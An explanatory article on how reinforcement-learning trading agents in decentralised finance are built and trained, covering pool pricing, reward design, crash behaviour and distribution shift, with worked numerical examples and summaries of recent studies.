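# Reinforcement-learning trading agents in decentralised finance: how they behave and fail under market stress

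## How decentralised finance and reinforcement-learning agents work

Decentralised finance (DeFi) is trading, lending and other financial services run by programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. These programs, called smart contracts, hold customers' assets and follow fixed instructions, so people can swap tokens or borrow against a deposit at any hour without approval from a broker or bank. Other programs use these services on their owners' behalf. Some follow a rule learned through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward.

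A learning agent here means a program whose trading or control rule came from reinforcement learning, whether or not it keeps learning once in use. Such agents can trade, supply tokens for others to trade against, or set the risk limits of a lending service. The main worry is that when prices fall fast, agents can make the fall worse by selling, withdrawing tokens or copying one another's trades. Most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation, and few known incidents on a live blockchain involve reinforcement learning.

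### How a pool sets its price

A stock exchange matches offers from buyers and sellers. Much DeFi trading instead uses an automated market maker (AMM), a pool of two or more tokens that sets prices with a fixed formula. Liquidity providers deposit the tokens and earn a fee on each trade in proportion to their share of the pool. Most AMMs use the constant-product rule that the exchange Uniswap made popular, according to *Concentrated Liquidity Provision* (Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues, 2026).

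Suppose the pool holds x units of one token and y of another. A trade must leave the product x × y unchanged, and the quoted price of the first token, in units of the second, is y/x. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, calculates how far an order moves that price. Depositing d units of the second token multiplies its reserve by 1 + d/y. The other reserve must shrink by the same factor, so the price is multiplied by (1 + d/y)². The log price therefore rises by 2 log(1 + d/y), or roughly 2d/y when d is small relative to y.

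For example, a pool holding 100 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 200,000 USDC (a token that tracks the US dollar) quotes a price of 2,000 USDC per ETH. A trader deposits 10,000 USDC, which is 5% of the USDC reserve. To keep the product of the two reserves at 20 million, the ETH reserve must fall to 95.24, so the trader receives 4.76 ETH at an average price of 2,100 USDC. The pool now quotes 2,205 USDC, a rise of 10.25%, or about 9.8% in log terms. If the pool charges a trading fee, it deducts the fee from the deposit before applying the formula. With a 0.3% fee, the trader would receive 4.75 ETH instead of 4.76.

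An order's effect on the price depends only on its size relative to the reserve. In a pool ten times as deep, the same 10,000 USDC would move the log price by 1%. If liquidity providers had already withdrawn half of both reserves from the original pool, the order would move the log price by 19%. Sales also move the price slightly more than purchases do. An order that takes 5% of the USDC out of the pool lowers the log price by 10.3%. Aldridge notes this asymmetry, which grows with the size of the order.

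Without fees, the pool is also path-independent, meaning that the final price depends on the net amount traded and not on how traders split it up. Ten agents that each take out USDC worth 1% of the starting reserve move the price as far as one agent taking out 10%, so a large price move can come from orders that each look small.

The formula does not use prices from other markets. If ETH drops to 1,800 on a large exchange, the pool's price stays at 2,000 until somebody trades. Arbitrageurs immediately sell ETH into the pool until its price roughly matches the exchange's, which leaves the liquidity providers with more of the token that has fallen. Newer pools let providers supply concentrated liquidity, which covers only a chosen price range and earns fees only while the price is within it.

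### Loans, price feeds and the order of transactions

DeFi loans need collateral worth more than the debt because the lending contract usually has no other claim on the borrower. Protocols such as Aave measure the safety margin with a health factor, which is the collateral's value times a liquidation threshold, divided by the debt. If a borrower deposits 10 ETH worth 2,000 USDC each and owes 12,000 USDC, an 80% threshold gives a health factor of 16,000/12,000, or 1.33. It drops below 1 when ETH falls below 1,500 USDC. Anyone can then liquidate the loan by repaying part of it and taking collateral at a discount. Selling that collateral can lower the price on which other loans depend.

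The contract cannot look up the price of ETH directly, so it relies on an oracle, a service that supplies on-chain programs with the price or exchange rate of an asset. If the oracle's price is out of date or distorted, the health factor will be wrong too, and sound loans may be liquidated or bad ones left open.

Each transaction requires a fee, called gas, which tends to rise when many people want to transact at once, so an agent has to consider when to act. Chionas and colleagues treat gas as a fixed charge each time a liquidity provider moves a position, so the provider must decide when a move is worth the fee.

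On many blockchains, a transaction waits in a public queue before it enters a block. Anyone can read the queue, see a large purchase coming, buy first and sell after the purchase has raised the price. Profit from choosing, inserting or reordering transactions in a block is called maximal extractable value (MEV), and the operators who look for it are called searchers. A trading agent therefore reveals its trades before they execute, unless it sends them to the block by a private route.

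### One trading agent, step by step

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent that makes one decision an hour. The agent trains on hourly prices of three crypto tokens from March 2024 to February 2026.

The *state* is what the agent observes. Here it consists of the price change over the last 4 and 24 hours, the volatility of the last 24 hourly returns, the fall from the seven-day high, the latest returns of the other two tokens, the gap between the hour's high and low, the time of day, and the agent's current position. The *action* is to sell, hold or buy. The agent's exposure ranges from 0 (no holding) to 1 (fully invested), and each sale or purchase changes it by 0.5. The agent cannot bet on a price fall.

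The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to increase. The basic version multiplies exposure by the token's next return, subtracts a cost for the amount traded, and divides the result by recent volatility. In hours that count as a market crash, it also subtracts a penalty proportional to exposure. Suppose the agent moves from half to fully invested, trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, hourly volatility is 1%, and the token then falls 2%. Outside a crash, the reward is (−2% − 0.05%)/1%, or −2.05. The reward accounts for caution or fairness to other traders only if someone writes them into the formula.

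A purchase now affects what the agent holds later, so training maximises the *discounted* sum of future rewards rather than a single hour's reward. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and one step an hour, a reward a day away counts for 79% of its size and one a week away for 18%. With γ = 0.9, a reward a day away counts for only 8%. With γ = 0, only the next step's reward counts.

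The *policy* is the rule that turns the state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest average discounted sum of rewards. This average covers the market conditions the agent encounters in training, so a rare catastrophe affects it only in proportion to its frequency and size.

*Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) describes the usual formal framework, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. Most trading agents are not given those probabilities. The liquidity provider trained in *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Brini, 2025), for example, starts without a model of how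 prices move or the formula that combines fees, gas and losses into its reward, and has to infer both from sequences of states, actions and rewards. With this approach, called model-free learning, the designer does not have to specify how the market behaves, but the agent depends on the sequences it encountered in training.

Aldridge and colleagues assume a market of AMMs, but they train the hourly trader on recorded prices, which its own orders do not change. This is a further limitation for DeFi, because the agent gets no training on price moves that its own orders would cause, such as the 9.8% move in the small pool above.

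### How training finds a policy

Value-based methods estimate how good each action is in each state and then pick the best. The estimate, written Q(s, a), is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small learning rate. The bracketed term is the surprise, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent expected. Suppose the agent valued buying at 0.50, received the −2.05 above, and values its best next action at 0.40. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, the surprise is −2.15, and this one bad hour lowers the estimate by a tenth of that amount, to 0.28.

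A table of Q values works for a few hundred states. Prices and volatilities can take infinitely many values, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q instead. Two techniques keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past steps and replays them in random order, which breaks the link between consecutive hours. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the training targets. The agent also takes random actions some of the time to keep discovering alternatives, and does so less often as training goes on.

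Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of ranking actions. REINFORCE, the oldest in common use, runs the policy for a period, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and changes the network's parameters so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. These sums are noisy, and if the market rose all week, nearly every action looks good. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the sum normally expected from that state, and learn from the difference.

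Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) discourages large changes to the policy in any one round of updates. It compares the probabilities that the new and old policies give to an action and removes the incentive to move them apart by more than a set margin, commonly 20%. PPO works well when actions are quantities rather than choices from a short list. Xu and Brini use it for agents that supply liquidity, as do Chionas and colleagues.

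The choice of algorithm can affect how an agent trades. On the hourly crypto data, Aldridge and colleagues found that DQN learned faster per sample because it reuses old steps, but its random exploration made its policy change abruptly during training. REINFORCE mostly traded less erratically. They call this pilot evidence, and it is suggestive at most, since they trained each configuration only once and judged the charts by eye.

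All these methods learn by making mistakes, and in a live market mistakes cost money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an advertising system at Meta in which random variation of about 5% in the bids, introduced only to gather training data, reduced performance by around half a percent. Designers of trading agents mostly avoid such losses by training on historical data or in a simulator, so the agent learns only about the kinds of crashes that the data or simulator contained. In the hourly crypto data, hours with a fall of more than 2% made up between 1.6% and 3.5% of the sample, depending on the token.

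### Three things that pass for adaptation

Writers often call trading agents adaptive. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) lists adaptability among the defining features of such systems, in contrast to older trading programs that execute predetermined strategies. "Adaptive" can describe at least three arrangements, which fail in different ways.

A fixed policy can act differently from minute to minute because its inputs change. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that used language models rather than reinforcement learning. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded real ETH against twelve tokens in Uniswap pools. The operators froze the model, its settings and the prompt template for the whole run, but the agents' trading still varied from hour to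 hour because prices, portfolios and their owners' instructions kept changing. A reinforcement-learning agent whose training has ended also reacts to a crash at once, but its training has already determined how it responds.

Retraining changes an agent's decision rule. *Architecture of Automated Crypto-Finance Agent* (Raheman, Hegyközi and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned DeFi portfolio agent whose price-prediction models would retrain at regular intervals on a sliding window of recent data. In tests on Bitcoin prices, the models did not beat holding the coin. They use supervised learning, but a reinforcement-learning agent can also retrain at intervals, or it can update continuously. Rawat describes how the ride-hailing company DiDi updates the learned values behind its driver assignments every ten seconds. A trading policy that keeps learning can learn from a crash while it is happening,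 but it can also learn from prices that its own sales, or those of similar agents, have just pushed down.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent changes the protocol's rules instead of trading under them. It might adjust the interest rate borrowers pay or the margin at which liquidation begins. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to interest rates in DeFi lending. A trading agent's error first hurts its owner and then affects others through prices, whereas a bad parameter directly affects every borrower and lender in the protocol. An agent that sets parameters may also use either a fixed policy or a retrained one, so a description of any system has to state both whether the policy still changes and what it controls.

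### What is actually in use

Public evidence does not show how many learning agents operate in DeFi, and general surveys describe trading agents differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, describes DeFi trading agents as often using reinforcement learning. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes them as acting on user intent or predefined rules, and DWF Labs' *will agents take over defi*, an investor's overview, likewise describes current trading models as following human-defined inputs. These general descriptions do not establish how many systems of each type hold money.

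*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) is the most careful study of deployment. It identified 1,035 projects that offered some form of DeFi trading or investment, from more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label, and examined ten prominent ones closely. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled funds. Two moved deposits between passive, interest-earning strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Of the three active traders, the two with published figures held only about $139,000 and $42,000 in November 2025. The ten were chosen for their size and variety, so these proportions are weak evidence about the other projects.

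Even for the four projects with public wallet addresses, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether software had started a given trade or a person had signed it by hand. Any study of this kind faces the same limit, because a blockchain records a wallet's transactions but not the rule, if any, behind them. They also interviewed contributors to two leading agent frameworks, who were more blunt about the agents' abilities than the marketing material was. The contributors said that most agents on one platform were basic connections to outside services, and the team behind the other held that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

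Some of the confusion comes from treating three kinds of software as one. Rule-based bots follow instructions written by a programmer, such as buying when prices in two pools differ by more than the cost of trading. Language-model agents read a description of the market and answer with a trade. Learning agents follow a policy trained on a trading reward. The last two are easy to confuse because developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models. Rawat describes the standard method, in which PPO tunes the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Because the reward is the raters' approval, this tuning does not train the model to keep a portfolio from being wiped out.

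There is now good evidence of how language-model agents behave in live trading. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) follow up the ETH experiment with a second fleet of 500 to 599 agents, which users created between June and August 2026 to trade perpetual futures, leveraged bets on a token's price with no expiry date. Most of these accounts traded simulated money at live prices. The fleet lost money, and it won 41% of its completed trades, compared with 50% for a similar group of retail traders. Its median leverage was five times the stake in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, but the share of positions ending in liquidation was about six times as high in the most volatile. A risk slider that users set in advance strongly influenced the leverage.

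Those results are not evidence about learning agents. The reward of the hourly trader described earlier depends on volatility, so training may lead it to take different positions in calm and volatile markets, though those positions may not be sensible. But limits and settings outside the model can determine risk more than the model does, and that lesson does apply to learning agents.

Within DeFi, automated trading is most clearly established in MEV. In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) examined arbitrage bots on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, from June 2025 to February 2026. Some bots find an opportunity off-chain and send one targeted transaction. Others send repeated transactions that check during execution whether an opportunity exists. Classifying bots by how they search does not show whether a programmer wrote their decision rules or training produced them.

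*The Origins of MEV* (2026), also from this area, gives the closest public description of a learning agent near live DeFi, an arbitrage agent for the Polygon blockchain. One neural network summarises the pools and their reserves, and another predicts the profit of a candidate route. The agent was trained with PPO on historical data, with a reward equal to profit minus gas and priority bids. The design requires a response in under ten milliseconds so that the agent can work on pending transactions. The study uses production bots' bids as evidence of which transactions create arbitrage opportunities. This suggests live use, but the study doesn't document what such an agent earned or how it behaved under market stress. *The Bidding Games* (2025) proposes a learned bidding policy for the same blockchain, where it typically counts five to eight active searchers a week, few enough that a single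 operator adopting a learned policy could matter.

Rawat counts a deployment as confirmed only if there is documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how its effect was measured. Systems in online advertising, ride-hailing and the cooling of buildings meet this standard. They mostly let the learner control one narrow part of an existing system, and their gains are typically a percent or two. Rawat does not count the best-known work on trade execution, which trained and tested policies on a year and a half of detailed NASDAQ order data, because the evaluation used only historical data. Documented live use is scarce even though research is plentiful. Hoque and colleagues reviewed 167 articles on reinforcement learning in finance from 2017 to 2025.

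Forecasts go well beyond this record. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes Alex Svanevik, head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicting that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. He may be right about agents in general, but his prediction doesn't distinguish those that learn from trading rewards from those that don't. The lack of documented learning agents doesn't show that there are none. A searcher with a profitable policy has good reason to keep it secret, and to an outside observer its transactions would look much like those of a well-written set of rules.

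## How the reward shapes an agent's behaviour in a crash

Outsiders can rarely see the policy behind a live agent, but researchers can write a reward, train an agent on it and watch what happens when prices fall. Aldridge and colleagues did this with the hourly crypto trader described earlier. They kept its inputs and actions and changed only the reward, which produced three types of trader. All three start from the basic reward described earlier, which in symbols is:

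reward = (e × R − c × |Δe|) / σ − λ × S × e

Here e is the agent's exposure after it trades, |Δe| is the absolute change in exposure, c is the trading cost, R is the token's next return and σ is the volatility of the last 24 hourly returns. S equals 1 during a market crash and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the crash penalty.

Dividing by volatility makes calm and turbulent periods comparable, but it also makes further losses reduce the reward less once a crash has begun. On 10 October 2025 AAVE, the token of the lending protocol Aave, lost 15.4% in one hour in log terms. If the other 23 returns in the window varied by about 1%, that hour alone would have raised σ to roughly 3.3%. A further 5% loss would then reduce a fully invested agent's reward by about 1.5 points, compared with 5 points before the crash. The crash penalty partly makes up for this because it does not shrink as volatility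 rises.

The *arbitrageur* also loses reward for volatility and for turnover, the amount it trades. The *manipulator* earns a bonus in proportion to turnover and gives little weight to later rewards. Aldridge and colleagues use it as a stand-in for front-running and for wash trading, in which a trader fakes activity by trading with itself. The *herd-follower* earns a bonus of κ × sign(m) × (e − 0.5), where m is the recent price change and κ sets the size of the bonus. After a fall, sign(m) is −1, so the bonus is positive for an agent that holds nothing (e = 0) and negative for one that is fully invested (e = 1).

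The names "arbitrageur" and "manipulator" are not literal. The arbitrageur trades one token in one market, so it has no price gap to exploit, and the manipulator trains on recorded prices, which its trades cannot change.

### One falling hour under three rewards

Suppose a token has just dropped 3% in an hour that counts as a crash. Each agent is half invested, expects a 0.4% rebound in the next hour and pays 0.1% of the amount it trades. Volatility is 2% and λ is 0.1. Aldridge and colleagues do not publish their weights and describe the arbitrageur's extra penalties only in words, so the remaining numbers are illustrative. The arbitrageur's reward falls by 0.05 times its exposure, as a volatility penalty, and by 0.05 times the amount it trades. The manipulator's reward rises by 0.2 times the amount it trades, and κ is 0.4.

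| Reward | Sell (to 0) | Hold (at 0.5) | Buy (to 1) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 | Buy |
| Arbitrageur | −0.050 | 0.025 | 0.000 | Hold |
| Manipulator | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.175 | Buy |
| Herd-follower | 0.175 | 0.050 | −0.125 | Sell |

Under the base reward, for example, holding scores 0.10 (half of 0.4%, divided by 2%). A crash penalty of 0.05 reduces this to 0.05.

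The agents have the same forecast and starting position, but one holds, one buys and one sells. Even selling is better than holding for the manipulator, because it earns a bonus for any trade. These differences depend on the expected rebound. If the agents expected a further fall of 0.4%, selling would be the best action under all three rewards. Giving agents different objectives therefore does not guarantee that they act differently, especially when they expect a fall to continue.

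### When the momentum bonus makes selling the best action

The herd-follower in the example sells even though it expects the price to rise. Aldridge proves when this happens. Take a herd-follower that is half invested and considers only the next reward (γ = 0), and let μ be the return it expects. It sells after every fall and buys after every rise if

κ > (|μ| + c) / σ + λ

The right-hand side adds up everything that could count against following the trend: an expected move the other way, the cost of trading and the crash penalty. In the example it is (0.4% + 0.1%)/2% + 0.1 = 0.35, which is less than κ, which is 0.4.

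The condition is stricter than a falling market requires because it also has to cover buying after a rise, when a crash penalty would discourage the purchase. After a fall, both the crash penalty and the momentum bonus encourage selling, so the penalty, though added for safety, makes it easier for the bonus to trigger a sale. In the example, any κ above 0.15 is enough to make the herd-follower sell.

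Aldridge's theorem is about an agent that ignores later rewards. An agent that takes them into account might hold instead of selling, since selling now changes what it can do next. Because the weights in the experiment are not public, readers cannot check whether the trained herd-following agents met the theorem's condition.

An agent trained on the correct reward may still not learn the best policy. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO agents in a simulated game where a broker fills clients' orders and decides how fast to offset the resulting position in the open market. The best rate was already known mathematically for every state. The researchers verified that the reward matched the broker's true objective and trained each agent for four million steps. When the only client was an informed trader, one kind of network came close to the best rate.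 When they added random orders from other clients, none of the PPO agents they tested did. The networks were able to represent the right action, since they could approximate it when given it directly as an example. But the part of each agent that estimates future reward could not reliably rank similar actions.

### What the trained agents did

Aldridge and colleagues trained each type with both DQN and REINFORCE. Besides AAVE, the tokens were ETC and SUI, the currencies of the Ethereum Classic and Sui blockchains. The researchers evaluated the agents on about 1,750 hours per token and counted an hour as stressed when the strategy's own return after costs was below −2%.

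Herd-followers had the most stress episodes, but also the shortest. Manipulators had the fewest, and theirs lasted longest, most visibly in a crash near the end of the evaluation period. Arbitrageurs had a moderate number. All the agents had far fewer stressed hours than the market because none was fully invested the whole time.

The rewards led the agents to rely on different information. The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to find the three most influential inputs for each type of agent. The hour of the day was among the top three for every type. The other two were the price changes over the last 4 and 24 hours for herd-followers, the fall from the seven-day high and the returns of the other tokens for arbitrageurs, and short-term volatility and the current position for manipulators.

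Arbitrageurs were the only type of agent whose reward included an extra penalty for volatility, yet those that kept trading had the most volatile returns. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to the agents constantly adjusting their exposure.

The herd-followers' stress episodes are short partly because selling after losses quickly reduces their exposure. Aldridge proves that if a herd-follower reacts to the last hour's return and changes its exposure in steps of 0.5, its own stress can last no more than two hours. Each losing hour triggers a sale, and after two sales it has no exposure left. The trained herd-followers responded to longer trends, so the limit does not strictly apply to them, but a similar mechanism probably explains much of the pattern. This mechanism limits only the agent's own losses, and its sales can prolong the fall for everyone else.

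These findings, too, are pilot evidence that the researchers judged by eye from charts. The agents trained separately, so the experiment cannot show how one type affects the market or another type. The paper does not give the dates of the evaluation periods, so it is unclear whether any agent faced the hour on 10 October 2025 in which all three tokens had their largest loss. The results and limitations sections describe one training run per configuration, but the methods section describes five, with averaged results. If there was only one, a different random start might have changed the ranking of the three types.

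### Agents that stopped trading

On AAVE and SUI, the arbitrageurs trained with REINFORCE ended up holding nothing, and their charts of volatility and risk-adjusted return are flat at zero. Aldridge and colleagues call this a degenerate solution under a strong volatility penalty.

Under such a reward, holding nothing may be close to the best policy. The average hourly log return over the sample was between −0.008% and 0.001%, depending on the token, while hourly volatility was around 1%. Being invested earned almost nothing on average, so an agent must predict well for its gains to exceed even a small penalty. In the worked example, raising the arbitrageur's volatility weight from 0.05 to 0.25 makes it sell despite the expected rebound.

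The training method may also contribute. REINFORCE draws its actions from the current policy, so an agent that has almost stopped buying collects little evidence about what buying would earn. DQN keeps collecting that evidence because it takes some actions at random. Chance may have played a part too, since the REINFORCE arbitrageur for ETC stayed active even though ETC lost three quarters of its value over the sample.

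An agent like this looks excellent in a crash if the test reports only losses. A fair test must also report how much the agent traded and what it earned in ordinary hours.

A penalty can also make an agent more active. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) trained a simulated market maker, a trader that continuously quotes a buying and a selling price for a stock. Trained on profit alone, it earned exactly zero for long stretches. The researchers suspect that it had learned to avoid losses by setting quotes that nobody would accept. A version with penalties for holding too much stock or too little cash quoted closer prices and earned more. Designers use similar inventory penalties for agents that supply liquidity. The evidence is thin, since the simulation had a single stock with constant volatility and no crashes. Still, the two studies suggest that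 inactivity can result from a penalty that is too strong or from a reward that gives the agent too little guidance on how to trade safely.

### Profit, Sharpe ratio, drawdown and CVaR

Designers can base the reward on several standard measures, and the choice matters most for rare, large losses. Suppose policy A gains 3% in 95% of training runs and loses 40% in the other 5%. Policy B gains 0.5% in 95% of runs and loses 5% in the rest. Policy C never invests. A has the highest average profit, at 0.85% against 0.23% for B. B has a higher Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) than A, at 0.19 against 0.09. C has the best conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return in the worst 5% of runs, at zero against −5% for B and −40% for A. An agent trained on CVaR alone will therefore never invest unless it can find a policy that makes money even in its worst runs.

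A reward based only on profit doesn't reflect how the agent reached the final result. Log returns add up over time, so an agent trained on them receives the same total reward for a steady month as for one in which it lost 60% and then recovered, if both end at the same value. A DeFi borrower might have been liquidated before the recovery.

The Sharpe ratio takes volatility into account, but it treats sudden gains and sudden losses alike. Because it describes a whole period, designers usually reward the agent for the change that each new return makes to the ratio. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) gives this reward as z − ½ × SR × z², where SR is the ratio so far and z is the latest return's distance from the running average, in standard deviations. With a ratio of 0.5, a return two standard deviations above average scores 1, but a return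 three above scores only 0.75. During a long fall, a run of losses can make the ratio negative, and this reward can then penalise a large loss less than a moderate one. With a ratio of −0.5, a return two standard deviations below average scores −1, but a return three below scores −0.75.

In the same paper, the agent's reward is reduced by a penalty proportional to the square of any increase in drawdown, which is the fall from the portfolio's previous peak. If the drawdown grows by ten percentage points in one step, the penalty is 100 units. If it grows by one point in each of ten steps, the penalties total only 10. This discourages sudden crashes far more than slow declines, and an agent whose portfolio stays at its low receives no further penalty.

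Training an agent to maximise a performance measure does not necessarily improve that measure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, Liu and Yang (2025) trained the same portfolio agent on three rewards and tested it on historical US stock returns from 2000 to 2020. With PPO, the agent achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.94 when trained on log returns, but only 0.41 when trained on a version of the Sharpe ratio. A reward that counted only downside volatility as risk produced 0.85. The best reward evidently also depends on the algorithm. With DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, the downside reward gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.62, compared with 0.42 for log returns, and also did better on the two other measures they report. This contradicts Liu and Yang's conclusion that log returns consistently work best. Monthly stock portfolios are also very different from hourly trading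 in a DeFi pool, so these results may not carry over.

Some designers combine several measures in one reward. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) adds up terms for return, downside volatility and performance against a benchmark, each with a weight that the designer chooses. The benchmark term can be positive in a crash, since an agent that loses 10% while the benchmark loses 20% has outperformed it. The weights determine whether the agent then aims to cut its losses or only to lose less than the benchmark.

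CVaR deals with rare losses most directly, but it is hard to train on. The usual method runs the policy many times and learns only from the worst runs. With 100 runs and a 5% threshold, it discards 95. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe how this slows learning, because the agent learns nothing from the runs that went well. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the problem "blindness to success" and shows that it can halt training when the worst results are all equal. This could easily happen in leveraged trading. If a tenth of the runs lose the whole stake, the worst 5% are identical and give no signal about which changes would help. Luo and Delage add a second objective that learns from every run, which made training more efficient in their tests.

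### Losses that fall on others

All these measures describe the agent's own account. In the earlier example of a small pool with 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, an agent that sells 5.26 ETH receives 10,000 USDC and pushes the price from 2,000 to 1,805. The sale costs the agent about 526 USDC compared with selling at the original price. At the pool's new price, another holder's 100 ETH is worth 19,500 USDC less. If a lending protocol takes its price from this pool, the health factor of the borrower who was at 1.33 falls to 1.20. Arbitrageurs will undo most of the move if ETH still trades at 2,000 elsewhere, but not if other markets are falling too.

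The seller's reward includes at most the 526 USDC cost, and an agent trained on recorded prices does not learn about even that. Switching the reward from profit to CVaR may make matters worse for other traders, because selling early is often a good way for an agent to limit its own worst losses.

*Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England, 2025) raises the same concern about ordinary financial markets, where individual institutions may not account for the combined effect of their trades. It also considers the more troubling possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has since warned that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market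 stress*). These are warnings about what could happen, not observations of deployed agents.

A designer could subtract an estimate of other people's losses from the agent's reward. A private trader has little reason to do this, because the agent would earn less and competitors' agents would not. A lending protocol has more reason to include its users' losses when it trains an agent to set interest rates, because bad loans threaten the protocol itself.

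## What happens when the market differs from the training data

Even with a well-chosen reward, training fits a policy to a particular set of market conditions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the agent trades. Markets shift all the time, but a crash is a severe shift because several conditions change at once and the agent has trained on few crashes.

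The hourly crypto data described earlier cover about 17,500 hours per token. If 2% of those hours contain a fall of more than 2%, the agent trains on about 350 such hours. Large falls tend to cluster, so these hours represent far fewer separate crashes, and the next crash may not resemble any of them.

Liquidity also tends to change with volatility. When prices swing widely, liquidity providers may withdraw, which makes selling more expensive when the agent has most reason to sell. In the small pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, selling 5.26 ETH costs about 5% of its value. If providers have withdrawn half of each reserve, the same sale costs 9.5%. An agent trained with a flat trading cost of 0.1% has not learned to trade when costs are this high.

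*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* compares a flat 0.1% trading cost with one that rises with volatility and order size. On historical prices of NASDAQ 100 stocks, one agent with default settings spent an average of $200,000 a day on trading under the flat cost and $8,000 under the variable cost. The share of the portfolio it traded each day fell from 19% to 1%.

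Recorded prices, like those in the hourly crypto experiment, also don't respond to the agent's own orders. In *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator*, Wang (2026) first tried to use historical data to train agents to carry out large orders cheaply, but every apparent gain from adapting turned out to be an artefact. Wang then built a simulated exchange that reacts to the agent, with two pools whose fees change as people trade, other traders who favour the cheaper pool, and an arbitrageur. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) similarly simulates a conventional exchange in which large orders use up the best offers and other traders react to the imbalance.

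### Frozen, retrained and continuously learning policies

A policy that isn't retrained can lose much of its advantage after a small change in the market. In Wang's simulation, the agent had 50 minutes to buy an amount equal to 5% of one pool's reserve. When it traded first in each one-minute step, its DQN policy saved 13.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the order's value compared with a well-tuned rule that looked one step ahead. The saving fell to 4.1 basis points when the same policy had to trade last, but an agent retrained to trade last saved 13.3.

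The simulation had no market crashes and nobody withdrew liquidity, so the order of transactions alone accounts for the loss. On a live blockchain, a trader often can't control that order. Retraining solved the problem because Wang knew what had changed and could simulate it, which is rarely possible during a crash.

Periodic retraining has a mixed record on real prices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained five algorithms on 20 large US stocks from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 2019 and 2020, a period that includes the Covid crash. They compared agents trained once with agents retrained before each new slice of the test period. Retraining reduced the largest drawdown for PPO (from 25% to 23%) and slightly for one other algorithm. It increased the drawdown for two and left it at 34% for DDPG, whose annual return fell from 56% to 30%. Wang and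 Zhang wrote the study in 2021, don't report how much results varied between training runs and don't mention trading costs, so the study is weak evidence for or against retraining.

Retraining also means choosing how much history to keep. Liu and Yang retrained their stock-portfolio agent once a year on data from the previous ten years. For a test in 2020, that data starts in 2010 and excludes the crash of 2008. A longer period would keep old crashes but give less weight to current conditions.

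A policy that learns continuously responds soonest to a change in the market, but one problem is that it can forget earlier lessons. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how adjusting a neural network to its latest task can erase what it learned from earlier ones, so a long calm period could wipe out a response learned in the last crash. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses remedies for trading agents, such as keeping some layers of the network unchanged and limiting changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data.

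The other problem is that agents help create the prices they learn from. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models this as a loop in which trading rules generate market data and retraining on that data produces the next rules. The loop may settle on rules that retraining leaves unchanged, but this is not an assumption of the model. Periodic retraining creates the same feedback with a longer delay.

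### Learning too slowly or too quickly

The speed of learning involves a trade-off that a single estimate can illustrate. Suppose an agent tracks the average hourly return from holding a token and updates its estimate every hour:

estimate ← estimate + α × (latest return − estimate)

After n updates, the old estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With a learning rate α of 0.01, it loses half its weight after about 69 updates, or almost three days. With α at 0.1, it does so after about 7 updates.

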